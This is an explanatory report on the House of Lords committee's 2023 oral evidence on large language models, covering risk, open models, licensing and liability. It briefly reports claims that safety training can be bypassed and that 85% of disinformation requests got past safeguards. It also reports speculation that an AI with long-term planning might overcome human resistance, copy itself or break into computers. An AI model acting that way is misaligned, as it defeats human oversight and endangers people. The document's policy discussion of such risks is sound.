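# The House of Lords inquiry into large language models: the oral evidence of autumn 2023

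## How the inquiry took evidence, and who appeared

In the autumn of 2023 the Communications and Digital Committee of the House of Lords, the unelected second chamber of the UK Parliament, held an inquiry into large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The committee, chaired by Baroness Stowell of Beeston, questioned 41 witnesses between 12 September and 28 November. They included computer scientists, AI companies, publishers, lawyers and regulators. The Government's chief scientific adviser and the minister for AI appeared on the last day. The committee also read more than 900 pages of written submissions. It published its conclusions in *Large language models and generative AI* in February 2024.

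A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to predict sequences, which enables it to write, summarise, translate and code. It bases its answers on what is probable and plausible given the patterns in that text, and it has no built-in check against the facts. This is partly why LLMs "hallucinate", or make false statements that sound right.

Neil Lawrence, professor of machine learning at Cambridge, compared LLMs to the MONIAC at the first hearing in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). The MONIAC, a machine in the Science Museum, uses water running between tanks to model the flow of money through the UK economy. Lawrence told the committee that an LLM is a "human analogue machine" in the same sense (Q2). It reconstructs human conversation from human data, and people go wrong when they also expect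 it to be as reliable as ordinary computer logic.

Three more terms recur in the hearings. An open model is one whose developer releases the parameters, or "weights" (the numbers that training adjusts), for others to download, run and adapt. The developer of a closed model keeps it on its own systems and lets others use it only through a service. Several company witnesses disliked the division, and Rob Sherman of Meta asked the committee at Q81 to think of a continuum. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most advanced capabilities of its time. There was no settled threshold in 2023, and Sherman said at Q75 that "nobody can agree on what it is or is not".

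### The committee and its powers

A select committee is a small group of members that a House of Parliament appoints to investigate a subject. Most Commons select committees each follow one government department. According to the UK Parliament's *Select Committees*, Lords committees take broader themes and draw on their members' specialist knowledge. The Communications and Digital Committee had 13 members, including a bishop, and its remit covered "the media, digital and the creative industries". Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist who held a research post at the Alan Turing Institute, was its specialist adviser for this inquiry.

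In practice, witnesses come before the committee voluntarily, though the rules in the House of Lords' *Companion to the Standing Orders and Guide to the Proceedings* (2017 edition) allow it to "send for persons, papers and records". It issues a formal summons only as a last resort, when someone whose evidence is vital has refused repeated invitations. If that person still refuses, the matter goes to the House as a possible contempt. The committee cannot compel anyone outside UK jurisdiction, which is a serious limit for an inquiry into an industry with most of its largest companies in the United States.

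A committee takes oral and written evidence. Oral evidence consists of answers in a public hearing, which the committee publishes as a transcript with numbered questions. One number often covers an exchange with several follow-ups. Written evidence consists of documents submitted to the committee, which publishes them without questioning their authors in public. In this inquiry, the documents have references from LLM0001 upwards.

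At the end of an inquiry, the chair presents a draft report and the committee settles the text by majority. Members may not publish a minority report, but the minutes record any amendments on which they voted. The Government has undertaken to reply in writing, within two months if possible, and the House normally holds a debate after the reply. A committee can recommend legislation, but only Parliament can pass it, and ministers do not have to agree with the committee.

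### The setting in 2023

Baroness Stowell opened the first hearing by saying the committee had chosen LLMs partly because they had entered "the public consciousness" with ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. She hoped a narrow inquiry would serve as a case study for the rest of AI.

The Government already had a policy for the committee to test. Its White Paper of March 2023, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, left existing sector regulators, such as Ofcom for communications and the Information Commissioner's Office for personal data, to regulate AI with the powers they already had. Ministers had also set up the Frontier AI Taskforce to build expertise on the most advanced models. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was among the first four witnesses.

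Policy changed during the hearings. On 1 and 2 November the Government hosted an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and the Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, a government body for testing advanced models. The committee held six of its 13 sessions, with 21 witnesses, before the summit and the other seven, with 20 witnesses, after it. Microsoft, Meta, Google DeepMind, the regulators and the minister all appeared after the summit, so they could cite it and the new institute as work in progress, as the company witnesses did. Asked at Q101 how fast industry and governments needed to agree safety standards, Zoubin Ghahramani of Google DeepMind said he hoped the institute would be running quickly. Witnesses also had to keep up with events abroad, where President Biden had just issued an executive order on AI and the European Union was still negotiating its AI Act.

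### The call for evidence

The inquiry opened on 7 July 2023, according to the dated list of documents in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023). Submissions closed on 5 September, a week before the first hearing. The committee wanted to know what had to happen "over the next 1–3 years" for the UK to respond to the opportunities and risks of LLMs. It chose this short period deliberately, and in the hearings members repeatedly asked witnesses about the next three years. Three years from the first hearing ended in September 2026, so the forecasts can now be compared with what happened.

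The call contained six main questions. Two concerned the technology: how LLMs would develop over three years, and what the greatest opportunities and risks were, with a supplementary question on how to think about risk at all. Three concerned domestic regulation:

- whether the White Paper dealt adequately with LLMs, and what the spread of open-source models implied;
- whether regulators had the expertise and resources they needed;
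- what other options existed, and at what stage of a system's life they would work best.

The last question asked how the UK compared with the EU, the US and China.

None of the six questions was about copyright, although the committee had noted in its introduction that rights over training data were uncertain. More than twenty organisations representing authors, musicians, publishers, illustrators and news companies wrote in about it anyway, and the committee gave copyright most of a hearing and a chapter of the report. The other two large disputes, over catastrophic risk and open models, were at least implicit in the questions.

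In addition to taking volunteered evidence, the committee sought information directly. On 14 September the Chair wrote to ten regulators to ask about their staffing, resources and powers. Their replies were published on 15 November. Six days later, four of the ten answered questions in person: the Competition and Markets Authority, Ofcom, the Information Commissioner's Office and the Equality and Human Rights Commission. The Chair exchanged further letters with the minister, Viscount Camrose, after the hearings had ended. In December, members visited Google, University College London and the software company Intuit, where they met small business owners.

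### The thirteen sessions

The witnesses and question numbers below come from the list in the committee's report, and the dates come from the transcripts. All the sessions took place in 2023.

| Date | Questions | Witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September | 1–11 | Ian Hogarth (Frontier AI Taskforce), Jean Innes (Alan Turing Institute), Neil Lawrence (Cambridge), Ben Brooks (Stability AI) |
| 19 September | 12–20 | Peter Waggett (IBM), Zoë Webster (BT), Francesco Marconi (Applied XL), Nathan Benaich (Air Street Capital) |
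| 19 September | 21–28 | Stuart Russell (Berkeley), Phil Blunsom (Cohere), Lyric Jain (Logically), Chris Anley (NCC Group) |
| 17 October | 29–36 | Wendy Hall (Southampton), Muffy Calder (Glasgow), Jeremy Silver (Digital Catapult) |
| 17 October | 37–45 | Florian Ostmann (Alan Turing Institute), Michael Birtwistle (Ada Lovelace Institute), Katherine Holden (techUK) |
| 24 October | 46–50 | Anu Bradford (Columbia), Mark MacCarthy (Georgetown), Paul Triolo (Center for Strategic and International Studies) |
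| 7 November | 51–63 | Dan Conway (Publishers Association), Arnav Joshi (Clifford Chance), Richard Mollet (RELX), Hayleigh Bosher (Brunel) |
| 8 November | 64–72 | Moez Draief (Mozilla.ai), Irene Solaiman (Hugging Face), John McDermid (York), Adriano Koshiyama (Holistic AI) |
| 14 November | 73–82 | Owen Larter (Microsoft), Rob Sherman (Meta) |
| 21 November | 83–94 | Hayley Fletcher (Competition and Markets Authority), Yih-Choung Teh (Ofcom), Stephen Almond (Information Commissioner's Office), Anna Boaden (Equality and Human Rights Commission) |
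| 21 November | 95–111 | Jonas Andrulis (Aleph Alpha), Zoubin Ghahramani (Google DeepMind) |
| 28 November | 112–129 | Angela McLean (Government Chief Scientific Adviser) |
| 28 November | 130–145 | Viscount Camrose (minister for AI), Lizzie Greenhalgh and Sam Cannicott (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology) |

The committee broadly moved from the technology to its regulation and finished with the Government. According to its notices for the sessions, it devoted 24 October to the rules taking shape in the US, the EU and China, and 8 November to open and closed models, safety testing and competition. According to the notice for 28 November, the final day, members planned to ask McLean what early warning the Government would have of a catastrophic risk. They planned to ask Camrose about the AI Safety Institute's spending, whether developers' voluntary testing pledges were enough,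 and copyright.

Seven model developers testified: Stability AI, IBM, Cohere, Microsoft, Meta, Aleph Alpha and Google DeepMind. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, and Mozilla.ai, an offshoot of the maker of the Firefox browser, gave an open-source perspective. Anthropic gave neither oral nor written evidence, although the report uses the company's model, Claude, as an example.

The companies' choice of witness affected what members could learn. Stability AI, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face sent policy staff, while IBM, Cohere and Google DeepMind sent researchers. When members asked about copyright in the later hearings, Sherman said at Q77 that he was not an expert in it, and a week later Ghahramani said the same at Q106. Members therefore heard the companies' general positions on training data but very little about what was in it. They also lost some answers to practical problems. Andrulis,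 the founder of the German company Aleph Alpha, joined by video while travelling. At Q105, after he had described the connection as "horrible", the Chair cut short an exchange on discrimination.

### OpenAI's absence

OpenAI, whose product had prompted much of the interest, never appeared. At the end of the hearing on 14 November, the Chair told viewers that the committee would hear the following week from "the research lab businesses, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Aleph Alpha". On 17 November, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and the company still had no settled leadership when the session began on the afternoon of 21 November.

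Baroness Stowell opened the session by explaining, for anyone expecting three witnesses, that nobody from OpenAI was available, "for reasons that I think are apparent to all of us". She did not name the reasons, though the timing leaves little doubt about them. She said she expected the company to honour its commitment and supply evidence before the inquiry closed. The committee's notice for 21 November lists only Google DeepMind and Aleph Alpha as AI labs. Baroness Fraser of Craigmaddie probably had the same events in mind when, at Q102, she raised "another hot topic" and asked Andrulis whether governance might be a risk for some developers. He replied by talking about the history of the open internet and the cost of complying with EU rules.

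At Q111 the Chair said she had meant to ask OpenAI whether it would carry out a reported threat to stop operating in the EU because of the AI Act. She instead asked Andrulis whether the UK was a better place than the EU for a firm like his. He called it a trick question and said it was too early to judge.

OpenAI did later submit written evidence (OpenAI, 2024; reference LLM0113), which became best known for what it said about copyrighted training data. The committee could quote the document but could not question anyone about it. At the hearing of 14 November, by contrast, Lord Foster of Bath asked Larter three times whether Microsoft accepted that creators should be paid when developers train commercial models on their work, and did not get a yes or a no. Microsoft could have left the issue out of a written statement, but the transcript records the evasion. If the committee had wanted to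 insist on OpenAI's attendance, it could not have compelled people outside the UK, including at least the company's leadership in San Francisco.

OpenAI was due to testify on 21 November 2023. The committee published its report on 2 February 2024, and the Government replied on 2 May, a month later than its two-month target. The House of Lords debated the report on 21 November 2024.

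## Catastrophic risk: what witnesses said and what the committee concluded

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee took its main evidence on the dangers of LLMs on 19 September 2023, and members returned to the subject until the last day of hearings. Baroness Stowell began at Q22 by asking whether LLMs presented a limited or an existential risk. Phil Blunsom, an Oxford professor and Cohere's chief scientist, answered first, followed by Stuart Russell. They largely agreed about the models of 2023 but differed over how much those models mattered as a step towards something more dangerous.

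### Blunsom and Russell

Blunsom used "existential" to mean a risk of human extinction and "limited" for anything less, including serious harms such as crime, election interference and threats to national security. He considered the risks from LLMs limited, and saw no strong existential risk that would call for a national response on the scale of those to nuclear proliferation or climate change.

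Russell said he "would not completely disagree" about LLMs as they stood. He did not think they were on the direct path to superintelligence (a system more capable than people), but he called them "a piece of the puzzle". He said researchers were still working out where the piece fitted, and that doing so would be a very big step towards superintelligence.

Russell said at Q23 that the largest missing piece was probably long-term planning in the real world. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, beats people by looking 60 or more moves ahead. A robot that sends its motors a command every millisecond and looks the same number of steps ahead plans for less than a tenth of a second. People avoid this problem by planning in layers. For example, someone decides to attend a meeting at the House of Lords and only later works out which foot to move first. Russell said a machine with that ability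 would be far more useful but also far more dangerous, since it would probably need long-term plans to overcome human resistance. Some of his colleagues thought there might be as little as five years to decide what to do. He was more conservative, but could not say with any certainty that there were more than 20.

On 21 November Jonas Andrulis of Aleph Alpha told the committee that LLMs would learn to use software tools, and that developers were already building "agents" around them (Q96). An agent carries out a task in several steps instead of only answering a question. Andrulis was right, and by late 2026 agents plan and complete long pieces of software work. Part of the ability that Russell found missing therefore now exists, at least on a computer. Russell also talked about the physical world, where this is harder.

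When the Chair asked what an existential risk would look like in practice, Russell described two routes. In the first, a system pursues an objective that its designers specified badly to its logical conclusion, which is lethal to people. In the second, which needs no single powerful machine, systems that converse with hundreds of millions of people might gradually shift opinion, for instance by making Western countries and China more hostile to each other, until a war began that nobody could explain. Russell drew an analogy with research showing that fairly simple learning algorithms in a competitive market learn to hold prices far above cost without communicating with each other. Lord Griffiths remarked that Russell had said all this with a smile, and that it had "frightened the life out of" him. The step from the pricing research to war is conjecture, and Russell put no probability on it.

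### Proof before release

Russell's practical proposal was that developers should make "safe AI systems" from the start, rather than try to make AI systems safe afterwards. The proposal did not depend on superintelligence. Developers at the time made models safer mainly by correcting them after the main training, with people marking down forbidden answers until the model stopped giving them. Russell told members at Q24 that this did not work well, and that several research groups, including his own, had found ways to bypass it.

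Russell thought regulators should treat LLMs as they treat nuclear power, by setting the requirement first and leaving developers to meet it. A nuclear regulator tells the operator what failure rate it will accept, and an operator who cannot show that the design meets it cannot build the plant. Russell did not think any developer could guarantee to a regulator that its model would not replicate itself.

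At Q27 he listed behaviours that should disqualify a model during testing and trigger a recall after release. They included copying itself, breaking into other computers, disclosing national secrets and helping terrorists to make biological weapons. He cited the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX as a precedent for recall. He thought software needed stricter treatment than aircraft because attackers copy a method that works, whereas seagulls do not learn to fly into engines when one of them does.

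Angela McLean, the Government's Chief Scientific Adviser, pointed out on 28 November that engineers can describe every step in a nuclear application with an equation (Q127). Nobody can do that for an LLM. Requiring strict proof would therefore have kept the 2023 models covered by the rule off the market. Russell accepted that developers could not yet meet such a standard, but argued that the obligation would force them to design systems they could understand and control. He also argued that regulators should not build rules around what developers could already satisfy.

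Chris Anley, chief scientist of the security company NCC Group, wanted to start with the White Paper and the existing regulators. If that was not enough for the longer-term risks, he said, governments would have to discuss the point at which AI stops being a product and becomes an offensive capability, as they already do with other dangerous technologies.

### Near-term harm

Baroness Harding moved the discussion to the next one to three years. Anley's company, which responds to many cyber incidents, had seen "little to no direct evidence" of AI in them. Its wider research had found anecdotal signs of criminals using AI to write fraudulent emails, build fake websites and clone voices. LLMs made attackers slightly more efficient and slightly more capable. Anley put the overall increase in cyber risk at "small to moderate". He added that even a moderate increase was worth watching, because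 ransomware had already raised the general level of risk so much.

Lyric Jain was more alarmed. He founded Logically, a company that detects disinformation for governments and social media platforms. He said the Internet Research Agency, a Russian operation, had spent some $10 million to $20 million targeting the 2016 US presidential election, and that experts believed someone could now repeat the campaign for about $1,000. Logically had also tested models with a random sample of disinformation requests, and 85% had got past the safeguards (Q26).

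Jain's $1,000 figure should be treated with caution. He told the committee that 60% to 80% of the original money had gone on creating and testing messages, which LLMs can automate. On those numbers the rest of the campaign cost between $2 million and $8 million, and he did not explain how that part had become almost free. In its report the committee made the narrower claim that a private individual could generate comparable *material* for $1,000. That is easier to believe, but cheap material does not by itself reach or persuade voters. Jain also ran a business that sells protection against the threat he described. He did not think a system yet existed that could run a whole influence campaign from a single instruction, but he expected that someone might build one within 12 to 18 months.

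Blunsom's main worry about LLMs themselves was that users would trust them too much, assuming that models that converse like people also reason like people. He said nobody should rely on them for decisions with serious consequences, such as those about medical treatment. Russell noted that OpenAI already advised against high-stakes uses in its terms.

### National security first

Ian Hogarth had explained the Government's priorities to the committee a week earlier. At Q3 he said that the computing power available to a given model had grown by a factor of 100 million in a decade, and might grow by as much as another factor of a million in the next. He expected "pretty breathtaking capabilities" to follow. That forecast runs to 2033, so it cannot be fully judged at the end of the committee's three-year period.

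Hogarth argued at Q5 that the state needed the Frontier AI Taskforce to check the safety of the most advanced models, because the private companies that had built them were "marking their own homework". When he arrived, the department had one researcher with a background in machine learning. Eleven weeks later he had recruited ten with expertise in frontier AI, and his advisory board included the head of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and leading AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio.

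He put national security first because officials were receiving warnings about cyber and biological attacks, and because he thought a new organisation achieves nothing if it tries to do everything. He cited the WannaCry ransomware attack, which had disrupted more than 80 NHS trusts, to show that a security failure affects ordinary patients. He called the decision "a sequencing challenge", since the opportunities could come later.

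Baroness Harding objected that the board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. Hogarth and Jean Innes had both held up the Warnock report of the 1980s, on human fertilisation and embryology, as a model of how Britain had handled a new technology. Baroness Harding reminded them that Mary Warnock was a philosopher, not a biologist. She thought Hogarth was assembling a single-discipline team. He replied that he had appointed a practising GP, Helen Stokes-Lampard, and that more members would follow.

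The gap had still not been filled in November, when the Bishop of Leeds raised it with McLean. McLean agreed that the questions were partly social and offered to suggest an ethicist to the new AI Safety Institute (Q120). An official later told the Bishop that the institute would need ethicists for its work on societal harms. The Bishop called this "a utilitarian understanding of ethics" and did not pursue the point (Q136).

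### The search for warning signs

On 21 November, Baroness Fraser of Craigmaddie asked Zoubin Ghahramani of Google DeepMind and Andrulis what indicators would warn of an AI catastrophe, like those health authorities have for a pandemic (Q101). Neither named one. Andrulis said the models had already done things that some of the best researchers had thought impossible, and that nobody was completely sure everything was under control. Ghahramani said his company had drawn up a classification of LLM risks in 2021 and used "red teaming", in which testers inside and outside the company try to make a system misbehave. He also wanted the AI Safety Institute to assess models as a third party. These are ways of finding faults in existing models, whereas Baroness Fraser had asked about the next generation.

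A week later McLean answered directly, "We cannot have those yet" (Q118). She could set out in detail how a single case of swine flu might become a pandemic, but there was no such "engineer's description" of the steps by which AI might lead to a catastrophe, so nobody could say which step to watch for. She said that writing this description was a job for the AI Safety Institute. She also wanted the field to adopt ordinary scientific practice, in which other researchers repeat an experiment and its author is ashamed if they cannot.

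McLean said there was room for wide disagreement among experts because there was "not that much evidence" (Q122), and she did not think the disagreement was between companies and universities. On testing, she said the field had not reached even the earliest stage of a drug trial (Q128). A new medicine is tested in the test tube, then usually in animals, then in a very few people, and the institute still had to devise the equivalents.

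She was more confident about near-term risks, which the Government had at least identified. But she was "extremely worried" about disinformation at the coming general election and did not think ministers were doing enough. Speaking personally, she favoured a public information campaign to show voters how people might try to trick them (Q119).

### Whether the regulators could cope

The regulators on whom the White Paper depended described differing remits and resources to the committee on 21 November. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) said it could act against both developers and users of a model wherever they processed personal data. Ofcom looked mainly at the services that reach the public. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) believed its powers extended to developers but had never tested them. It worried that a victim of discrimination would have to prove a case against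 an algorithm that even its makers might not understand (QQ 86–87). Ofcom had 60 data scientists and machine-learning experts and the ICO had nine specialists in AI governance, while the EHRC had no staff in either category. The EHRC's budget had not risen in ten years, which Anna Boaden described as a real-terms cut of about 30%, and it expected litigation over AI to cost far more than it could afford (Q88). The committee recommended giving the main regulators standard powers to gather information and audit AI systems, with meaningful sanctions for serious wrongdoing.

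### The committee's findings

In chapter 5 of its report, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee tried to compare these risks using a scale from the National Risk Register, the Government's public list of emergencies that could strike the UK. On that scale, a "moderate" event kills between 41 and 200 people or costs hundreds of millions of pounds, and a "catastrophic" one kills more than 1,000 or costs tens of billions.

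The committee expected the immediate security risks from cyber attacks, terrorism, synthetic child sexual abuse material and disinformation to be minor to moderate. In each area, it expected LLMs to make existing crimes easier before they made new ones possible. This assessment closely followed the evidence of Anley and Blunsom. Even so, the committee's "reasonable worst case" for disinformation was a national election whose result people disputed for years, a harm that a scale of deaths and costs does not measure well.

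The committee examined three routes to catastrophe: a chemical or biological attack, highly destructive cyber tools, and the failure of a model connected to critical infrastructure such as the power grid. It judged catastrophe unlikely within three years, but would not rule it out while the abilities of the next generation of models remained unclear. It accepted almost all of McLean's evidence on indicators, and described the lack of indicators as an "intelligence blind spot". It asked the AI Safety Institute to publish, as an immediate priority, an assessment of the engineering pathways to catastrophe and their warning signs.

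The committee was firmer about existential risk, calling it "almost certain" that none would materialise within three years and "highly likely" that none would within a decade. It described wider concerns as "exaggerated" in the executive summary but used milder wording in the chapter itself, where members hoped that concern would decline as understanding grew and said the Government still had a duty to monitor every possibility. They reasoned that systems capable of such harm did not exist, that experts disagreed about whether they ever would, and that several witnesses thought the subject was drawing attention away from smaller and more immediate harms.

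These timescales are hard to reconcile with the rest of the chapter. The committee was nearly sure about three years and fairly sure about ten, yet it had just found that there were no warning indicators for a rapid escalation in capabilities. Elsewhere in the report it called unexpected leaps in capability a "realistic possibility" and said they were hard to forecast. It also cited surveys that gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2035, and Russell's refusal to rule out the necessary advances within 20 years. Members could reply that human-level AI is not in itself a disaster, and that a dangerous system would need abilities no model had in early 2024. That is a fair basis for confidence over three years but a weak one over ten, particularly now that agents have begun to supply one of the missing abilities.

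### Too much attention to safety

The committee thought the Government had become preoccupied with the most extreme risks, and cited a series of changes during 2023 as evidence. In April ministers announced £100 million for a taskforce to build up British capability and encourage adoption. In July they disbanded the AI Council, an advisory body whose job included promoting the use of AI. By September the taskforce's name included "Frontier" and its mission centred on risk. Wendy Hall of Southampton, who had sat on the AI Council, told the committee that the Government had "pivoted" to focus narrowly on safety and security risks (Q30).

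On 28 November, Viscount Camrose told the committee that the choice between safety and innovation was a false one, since people would not adopt AI they could not trust. But he acknowledged that the emphasis had shifted after the White Paper, and wished that ministers could talk about both equally (Q131). McLean maintained that the work had stayed balanced, regardless of how the summit had affected the headlines (Q113).

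The evidence on funding supports the committee's conclusion. Camrose said the AI Safety Institute would receive £400 million over the rest of the decade (Q134). When Baroness Harding asked for the budget of the central team meant to track all AI risks for the regulators, his official did not know (Q135). The department later reported that ten people there worked on evaluating risk. On 21 November, eight months after the White Paper, regulators still did not know what form the central support would take.

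In its report, the committee asked ministers to "rebalance" towards opportunity and near-term risk. It did not ask them to give up on safety, and it argued that safety depends on industry. Moez Draief of Mozilla.ai had told members that people learn the skills needed for safety work by building and testing commercial models (Q70). A country without companies that build such models would struggle to find experts for its safety institute, and the committee feared that the country would also lose influence over international standards.

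### Mandatory tests

The committee wanted less talk of extreme risk but firmer law on it. At the time, developers gave the Government access to their models voluntarily. Camrose defended this as a way to learn what worked and to keep the industry cooperative, and his official Lizzie Greenhalgh added that the institute could start at once instead of waiting for Parliament (Q139). Camrose had no objection in principle to legislation and suspected binding requirements would come at some point, but he gave no date (Q137).

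The Bishop of Leeds asked what would happen if a company ignored the Government's safety advice. Camrose said the company might be breaking an existing rule, and that if it was not, that would be "a piece of evidence" for new regulation (Q139). He also confirmed that no Chinese company had signed up to the testing agreements (Q141).

The committee called it "naïve" to rely on such agreements in the long term. The upheaval at OpenAI had shown that the people a government makes a deal with can change suddenly. Powerful models would also come from countries where Britain could not rely on goodwill. If a company released a dangerous model, it was unclear whether anyone in the UK could force the company to withdraw it or a website to take it down. The committee therefore recommended mandatory safety tests for "high-risk high-impact" models. Developers would have to share the results with the Government,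 which would gain powers to require changes, suspend a release, order a recall and issue take-down notices.

McLean had said that the tests did not exist, and Adriano Koshiyama of the audit firm Holistic AI had warned that agreeing on a pass mark would be hard (Q70). The committee left the AI Safety Institute to develop the tests and agree on a pass mark, working with industry, regulators and civil society. It also concluded that extensive primary legislation aimed solely at LLMs was not yet appropriate. But ministers would probably need at least a short Act of Parliament to order a recall.

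The committee also did not specify which models the tests would cover. It considered size, computing power, cost and capability as criteria. It thought capability was the best guide but the hardest to measure, and it preferred a mix of criteria that could change with the technology. Its only firm condition was that the criteria should not shut out competitors, especially developers of open models.

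## Open models, licensing and regulatory capture

The committee's concern for open models went back to its first hearing, on 12 September 2023, when Baroness Featherstone asked whether power would lie with the big technology companies or with open-source AI, and what would be best for the UK (Q10). She thought open models would be hard to regulate, while closed ones could be regulated but served companies whose motive was profit.

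### Two sets of faults

Ian Hogarth of the Frontier AI Taskforce told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that outsiders did not know what OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on, which left questions about bias and intellectual property unanswered. Closed models could also concentrate the market, because the company with the best model attracts customers whose money pays for its next one. A government that wanted to use an LLM on sensitive taxpayer data had to choose between sending the data to a company such as Google or OpenAI and running its own system.

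Hogarth's main objection to open models was that nobody can withdraw one once others have copied it. He said a closed model gives a government "something closer to an off switch". Criminals had already adapted open image generators to produce child sexual abuse material. Openness also speeds up the whole field, which is a drawback if capabilities are already ahead of safety. He also warned members not to mistake a business strategy for altruism. Google had developed Android as an open system to catch up with Apple, and he saw commercial aims behind the open releases of Meta and Stability AI.

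Ben Brooks of Stability AI agreed with much of this, but said the choice was not "either/or". He said a hospital could inspect an open model before building a chatbot on it, and could keep its data in-house. A small firm could adapt an open model without spending £10 million or £100 million on training its own. Stability AI had adapted Meta's Llama 2 within days, and people downloaded the result about 300,000 times in a month (Q3). He admitted that the longer supply chain of open models was a weakness, because when one company trains the model, another adapts it and a third builds the product, it may be unclear who should deal with which risk.

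Brooks also thought that people confused three separate risks. The first is that someone uses an unsuitable model for a sensitive task, such as financial advice. He wanted the sector's regulator to set a minimum standard of reliability for such tasks. The second is that a very large model turns out to have a dangerous ability, such as helping to design a harmful molecule. He accepted that developers of such models might have to pass an evaluation before release. The third is deliberate misuse, which he thought developers, app makers and social media platforms could each reduce but none could eliminate. Open and closed models differ little on the first risk but most on misuse, because someone who has a copy of a model can retrain it to remove its safeguards.

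Neil Lawrence of Cambridge saw "a very serious danger of regulatory capture", in which rules or regulators come to serve the firms they are supposed to control (Q3). He said that open-source software had once allowed Google to compete with Microsoft, and that today's large companies did not want newcomers to disrupt them in the same way. He accepted that the security arguments were serious, but feared that leaving large companies in control would amount to "autocracy by the back door" (Q10).

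### What openness achieves

On 8 November Baroness Fraser of Craigmaddie asked Moez Draief of Mozilla.ai how much a developer had to publish for a model to count as open. He could not give a minimum (Q65). A developer can release the training data, the training process, the weights or the performance tests, in any combination. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that openness was not the same as access, because researchers might be free to download a large model but lack the computers to run it (Q67). John McDermid, who studies safety-critical systems at York, doubted that seeing billions of weights would tell him anything. He would rather know whether the training data matched the setting where people would use the model.

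In a deliberately provocative question, Baroness Harding asked whether both camps were simply defending their profits (Q67). Adriano Koshiyama of the audit firm Holistic AI recalled that a client, a large IT company, had wanted arguments for closed systems. He found one in facial recognition, where researchers had shown that widely available open-source programs were biased by race, gender and age, yet nobody had fixed them and people still used them. A company selling a closed program could pay for independent testing and accept liability if something went wrong.

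This example counts against Draief's argument that open software is safer because more people can examine and repair it. Publication helps people find a fault but does not oblige anyone to correct it. However, Koshiyama found open models easier to audit, because he did not have to deal with a company's developers and IT department to access them (Q72).

Draief warned that if testing became very onerous, only a few companies would be able to afford it (Q68). McDermid expected independent testing to encourage competition, as safety ratings do among carmakers, if the results were published on a scale people could understand (Q69). Both could be right, since ratings would give companies a reason to compete on safety, but only those companies that could pay for the tests.

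### Microsoft's licences and Meta's assessments

Microsoft and Meta set out rival schemes on 14 November (Q76). Owen Larter of Microsoft divided AI into three layers: applications, the models underneath them, and the computing centres that train and run the models. He would leave applications to existing laws and regulators. He wanted licences for the other two layers, but only for models more capable than those of 2023 and the centres that handled them. To get a licence, a developer would have to test its model thoroughly, deal with the risks it found, protect the model from theft and share information with governments. The operator of the computing centre would also need very strong security.

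Rob Sherman of Meta argued against licensing in his evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. He said that Microsoft and Meta could cope with a system of prior approval but smaller competitors could not. He preferred requiring companies to assess a model against agreed standards before release and document the result, which a regulator could inspect afterwards. Baroness Harding compared this to company accounts, which must follow a standard form but are not approved in advance by the Government, and Sherman said that was "exactly right".

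Each scheme suited the company that proposed it. Microsoft ran large computing centres and was the main backer of OpenAI, whose best models were closed. It could expect to qualify for both kinds of licence, and any restriction on releasing powerful weights would hurt Meta more. Meta gave its LLaMA models away and benefited indirectly, as Sherman explained (Q75). Outside developers had made LLaMA 1 efficient enough to run on a laptop, volunteers tested Meta's models for weaknesses, and people with better creative tools would use its platforms more.

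Either company could be right despite its self-interest. Sherman was right that the fixed cost of a licence is a greater burden for a small firm. But Brooks had put the cost of developing GPT-4 at about $100 million, and the committee's report cites a forecast of $600 million to $3 billion for the most advanced models within three years. A company that can spend that much can afford to apply for a licence. The objection is much stronger if governments set the threshold too low, or if small firms need a licence to adapt someone else's model. Larter's assurance that licensing would cover only future frontier models therefore meant little, because nobody had a definition of the frontier.

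Sherman's scheme has a different problem, because after-the-fact inspection is least effective for open models, the kind of release that Meta favoured. A company can withdraw a closed model if a regulator finds that the company's assessment of it was poor, but by then it may be too late to withdraw an open one.

The companies were closer on openness itself. At Q81 the Chair suggested that both were now advocating a "mixed economy" of open and closed models, and asked whether they had shifted, which both denied. Sherman said Meta had already decided against releasing one of its voice-generation systems openly. Larter said Microsoft had long supported open source, but that open source would probably be inappropriate for highly capable models that posed a significant risk.

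### Recall and liability

The Bishop of Leeds quoted Hogarth's remark about the off switch to both witnesses (Q75). Sherman acknowledged that open models brought "additional challenges", then moved on to the need to identify specific risks. The Chair returned to the issue a few minutes later and asked whether a company could now stop the spread of an unsafe model or recall it like any other product.

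Sherman said it depended on the technology and its use. He talked about checks before release, Meta's guide for responsible use, filters on a model's output and the terms of its licence, none of which is a recall. The Chair, short of time, asked to move on unless Larter had something very different to add, and he let her. Microsoft therefore never answered, although it had the easier case to make.

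Solaiman had come closer to an answer the week before, when she said that Hugging Face could take a model's weights down from its site (Q69). This makes the model harder to find but does not remove the copies people already have. The provider of a closed model can end access by switching off the service, unless someone has stolen the weights. The risk of theft is a good reason for Larter's security conditions, whether or not one supports his licences.

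Baroness Harding also asked who should be liable when a model causes harm, given the number of companies involved (Q76). Sherman said that developers should be responsible for being open about a model's limits, companies that put it into a product for checking that it is suitable, and users for any misuse. Larter agreed that everyone in the chain should bear some responsibility, but neither witness explained how a court would divide the damages.

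McDermid thought liability belonged with the manufacturer, because these systems were too complex for users to take it on (Q70). He found the position harder if the user had retrained the model, which open models allow. Investigators can often trace an aviation failure to a design flaw or poor maintenance, but nobody could yet do this reliably for an LLM. He expected the uncertainty to keep "some lawyers and expert witnesses quite rich". He suggested asking the Law Commission to examine the problem, and the committee recommended a legal review of liability.

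### Europe, the United States and China

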